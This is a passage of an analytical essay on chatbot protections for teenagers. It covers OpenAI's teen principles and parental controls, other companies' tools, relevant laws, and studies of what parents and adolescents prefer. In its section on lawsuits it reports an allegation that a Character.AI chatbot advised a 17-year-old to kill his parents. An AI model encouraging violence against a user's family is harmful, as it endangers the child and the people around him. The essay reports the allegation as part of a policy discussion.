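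Even researchers who collect young people's own conversations tend to have adults judge those conversations. *YouthSafe* (2025) presents a model for detecting risks to young users. Eleven teenagers and four young adults shared their own conversations with chatbots for the study, and adult volunteers labelled the risks.

### What OpenAI fixes and what a parent can set

OpenAI first has to work out which users are minors. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), since August 2026 it has put users into a version called ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the company said it would treat users as minors when it was unsure and let adults prove their age. English law, by contrast, presumes that adults have capacity until someone shows otherwise. OpenAI's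 presumption is easier to defend than it would be in a hospital, because a misjudged adult temporarily loses some features rather than the right to refuse an operation.

Everyone in the teen version gets the same basic rules, which OpenAI calls its under-18 principles. They commit ChatGPT to putting safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging teenagers to seek support from people offline, treating them neither as small children nor as adults, and being open about what to expect. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Before publishing the principles, OpenAI showed them to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. Its announcement does not name any teenagers or parents among the people it consulted.

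A parent gets some control by linking her account to the teenager's. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* sets out the options, of which these are the main ones:

| Matter | Default | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under-18 principles | On | Nobody in the family |
| Extra filter for sensitive content | On | The parent, in some cases |
| Use of the teenager's chats to improve models | On | The parent |
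| Memory of earlier chats | On, except in some regions | The parent |
| Voice and image generation | On | The parent |
| Starting new chats in study mode, which guides pupils instead of just giving answers | Off | The parent |
| Hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT | None | The parent |
| Health features | On where available | The parent can block them; the teenager chooses which data to connect |
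| Link between the accounts | None | Both must agree to it, and either can end it |

Most of these settings turn a feature on or off. None lets a parent decide how ChatGPT answers a question about religion, dating or a quarrel at home. A parent can turn off the filter for sensitive content, but the other protections for teenagers stay in place.

Some of the defaults are controversial. Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget for *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* that memory was among the features most likely to make users attached to ChatGPT. Defaults matter because a parent who never links an account cannot change them.

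Parents cannot read their children's conversations. They receive an alert if trained reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm or signs of an eating disorder, or if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The alert may briefly describe the type of concern but never includes the conversation. OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that the company aims to send alerts within an hour.

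### What the teenager can refuse

A teenager can decline a parent's invitation to link accounts, or end the link later. If she ends it, OpenAI tells the parent, who can no longer change her settings or receive alerts. OpenAI's own rules still apply to her. A parent who pays for the phone can insist on the link, but a determined teenager can still refuse or end it.

Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. This avoids the question Hibbard left open about parents who disagree by giving the linked parent control of all the settings. If the father wants study mode every evening and the mother does not, the linked parent decides, and OpenAI does not ask which of them understands their son better.

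When OpenAI decides that a user linked to a parent's account has turned 18, it ends the link, removes the parental controls, turns off the protections for teenagers and notifies both the user and the parent. Until then, the options are the same for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, so the teenager's own view counts for more only if the parent relaxes the settings or the teenager ends the link.

The date when parental control ends may also be wrong, because it can depend on an estimate of the user's age. If OpenAI mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, the parent loses control two years early. The teenager can correct the mistake by verifying his age, but the parent cannot do it for him. She can send another invitation, but it takes effect only if he accepts it.

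OpenAI makes no similar arrangement for adults who are not competent. A 30-year-old with an intellectual disability may use ChatGPT much as a 13-year-old would, but parental controls are only for teenagers. Adults can instead choose a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may notify about a serious risk of suicide. This respects an adult's choice of helper, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't understand why they might need one.

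### Other companies, laws and lawsuits

Other large companies have given parents less detailed control. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, found that most tools only controlled whether, when and where a child could use AI. Google's Family Link let a guardian turn Gemini on or off, and Microsoft's Family Safety could block its Copilot assistant. Amazon's Alexa+ Kids let parents set limits on content and time. According to Driscoll and colleagues, a child who got access to such a chatbot usually got the standard version for all users. A parent who could only block or allow Gemini could not allow help with fractions while blocking advice about a boyfriend.

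American law gives parents a say mainly over younger children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13, which is probably why ChatGPT for Teens starts at that age. For older minors, a 2025 California law on companion chatbots instead puts duties on the company, whatever the parents think. An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell her that she is talking to an AI and remind her at least every three hours to take a break.

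Parents have also sued chatbot companies. Driscoll and colleagues describe lawsuits accusing the companies of isolating children from their families, undermining parental authority and denigrating religious or cultural values. One lawsuit alleges that a chatbot from Character.AI, which offers role-play with invented characters, advised a 17-year-old to kill his parents. The parents complain partly about harm to the child and partly about a company taking over their role.

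### Warm or plain

Parents and teenagers want slightly different chatbots. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American parents and their children aged 11 to 15 two conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose group had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot wrote warmly in the first person, telling her it cared and was proud of her. In the other, it was kind but plainer, and mentioned that AI does not experience feelings. Both encouraged her to talk to the group again.

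| Preferred style | Adolescents | Parents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Plain | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These figures leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. They also compare the two groups as a whole, so they do not show how often a mother agreed with her own son.

It is unclear whether the parents chose for their adolescents or for themselves. Kim and colleagues say in their aims that parents chose a style for their adolescent, but they say in their procedure that participants chose the chatbot they would prefer in their own lives. If the parents answered for themselves, the table compares adults' tastes with adolescents' and contains no proxy answers.

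If a developer fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices, ignoring people who liked both styles equally, the warm conversation would lead by about 1.6 points using the adolescents' choices and by about 0.6 using the parents'. Training on either group's ratings would therefore push a chatbot towards the warm style, but less strongly with the parents' ratings.

OpenAI's under-18 principles discourage a chatbot from saying that it cares or is proud, because this implies that it has feelings. The company has therefore decided against a style that most of the adolescents and about half of the parents preferred.

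It may have been right to do so. Adolescents who preferred the warm style were more anxious than those who preferred the plain one, averaging 51.3 against 44.9 on a scale where 50 is typical. Their parents also reported worse family relationships, with average scores of 46.6 against 51.9. Kim and colleagues worry that such adolescents could come to rely on the chatbot emotionally. But the participants read only one short exchange in each style, so the study cannot show whether warmth would make an anxious child dependent or give her comfort she was not getting elsewhere. The adolescents did not find the warm style significantly more helpful, which suggests that a plain chatbot could still give useful advice if they were willing to talk to it.

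### What parents notice

Parents and teenagers also describe different risks and benefits when nobody asks them to choose. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,489 posts about AI companions from Reddit forums for teenagers and 139 from forums for parents. They counted any chatbot used for company, emotional support or role-play as an AI companion. They used a language model to sort the posts, after checking its work against human readers.

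| What the post mentions | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using AI for emotional support or personal advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues think the differences depend on what a parent can notice. Hours of chatting every night are easy to spot, and a sexual message stands out if the parent reads the log. A conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other. Similarly, in health surveys, parents report a child's walking much more accurately than a child's sadness.

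The posts come from different families, and parents probably write to a forum when something has alarmed them, so the 47% doesn't mean that nearly half of all parents worry mainly about sex. But teenagers raise the danger of becoming dependent slightly more often than parents do, which suggests that they are aware of it.

What parents notice also affects how they respond. In the parents' forums, 39% of posts described restricting AI use and 37% described supervising it, while only 3% described using the chatbot together with the child. A father who blocks a companion app because of one sexual message may not know that his son also used it to talk about being bullied.

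Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 and found that the parents wanted much finer control. They showed each parent 12 invented exchanges that looked mostly harmless. In one, a child asks whether she can climb on the roof to see the stars better. Parents wanted the chatbot to find out what a child meant by an unclear question, correct misunderstandings, use language suited to the child's age and refer the child to a person when necessary. Most also wanted immediate alerts about sensitive topics.

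Some of these requests fit easily within OpenAI's rules, but others would give parents more power over what the chatbot tells their children. Parents interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) worried that AI companions would promote values that conflict with their family's beliefs about sexual identity, sexual behaviour and politics. A chatbot would have to give different answers to different households to satisfy them all. The children might want other answers still, which the interviews with parents cannot reveal.

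### Training on parents' judgements

*CAREBench* comes close to adjusting an AI system to parents' preferences. Its panel of 30 parents marked chatbot responses as acceptable or unacceptable, and compared pairs of responses. The researchers used these judgements to calibrate three language models that grade other chatbots. Seven leading chatbots then failed on 2% to 58% of the prompts. *CAREBench* does not train chatbots directly on the parents' judgements, but a developer who wanted a better grade would have to bring its chatbot's responses closer to what the parents accepted.

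The parents did not always agree. When a second parent marked the responses to 30 of the prompts, the two gave the same verdict 78% of the time (kappa 0.525). In 120 comparisons between two responses, each preferred a different one 17.5% of the time. A system built on the panel's judgements would sometimes give a child a response that her own parents would reject. A psychologist, rather than the parents, judged the responses on emotional dependency and mental illness. This made sense if parents tend to notice sexual content but miss emotional support.

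One panel also cannot represent a country. For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, three people from each country compared 50 pairs of responses using guidelines about their own culture, and they disagreed with each other much more in some countries than in others. Adults also decided whether the simulated children's follow-up questions were plausible for ages 7 to 11, so adults judged both sides of the conversation.

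A better method would ask people for their reasons. In Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues' *CoVal* (2026), participants in OpenAI's consultation ranked responses and also rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Asking parents and teenagers to do the same could show whether the two groups disagree about warmth itself or about claims to have feelings. If they disagree only about the claims, a chatbot could be warm without making them.

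Teenagers and adults would need to be treated as separate groups. Hitzig and colleagues produced a short list of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, but warn that the list often reflects the dominant views among participants. If a few teenagers joined a mostly adult panel, the list could easily leave out whatever mattered only to them.

### The child's say and the parent's authority

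The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child supports asking teenagers directly. Under Article 12, a child who can form her own views has the right to express them in all matters affecting her, and adults must give them due weight according to her age and maturity, but she has no right to make the decision herself. UNICEF's 2021 *Policy guidance on AI for children* applies the same idea to technology and recommends that children take part in designing and developing AI systems. The convention binds governments, not companies, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

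Teenagers can help evaluate AI systems as well as state their tastes. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025), researchers found that 17 teenagers in a workshop could insightfully look for problems in common AI systems. One small workshop can't show that most teenagers could do this, but it makes excluding all of them from decisions about chatbot behavior hard to justify. Teenagers also know things about using chatbots that adults would have to guess, such as what makes a warning easy to ignore.

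Part of the case for letting parents decide is that they know the child and will live with the results. The chief executive of the American Psychological Association also wants trusted adults to supervise and discuss young people's use of AI. If parents have no say in a chatbot's values, the child may not have one either. Company staff choose for millions of families they have never met, and their employer benefits when teenagers like the product.

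These arguments support some parental powers better than others. A father can reasonably decide that his 13-year-old daughter may not use a chatbot after nine in the evening, just as he decides when she comes home. He has a weaker claim to make it tell her something false, such as that contraception never works. He may tell her what he believes about sex, but she should be able to get accurate information from someone else. An intermediate case is a question on which families disagree. A chatbot could tell her that they disagree and encourage her to ask her father what he thinks.

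### When the parent is the reason she needs help

Parental control is most dangerous when a teenager needs help because of a parent. Suppose a 15-year-old whose account is linked to her father's tells ChatGPT that he hits her and that she has started cutting herself. OpenAI's refusal to show parents the conversation protects her, but the alert about self-harm would go to him. It would not repeat what she wrote about him, but he would learn from it that she had been talking about her distress. If she unlinked the accounts first, he would receive a notice of that too.

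OpenAI's published account of the alerts includes no exception for this case. An adult can choose whom OpenAI should contact, while the teenager can only link to a parent or guardian. OpenAI could let her name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and let its reviewers alert that person when the conversation suggests that a parent is the cause. Courts already take decisions away from parents who seriously endanger a child, but they hear evidence first, whereas a reviewer would have a few messages and perhaps an hour to decide.

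Some reviewers would make mistakes, such as taking an angry exaggeration literally and leaving out a mother who would have helped. Even then, an alert to the aunt would bring in an adult who knows the girl, whereas an alert to a violent father could put her in more danger. Such cases may also be more common among the heaviest chatbot users than among teenagers in general, if the adolescents most drawn to a warm chatbot tend to be those who get on worst with their families.
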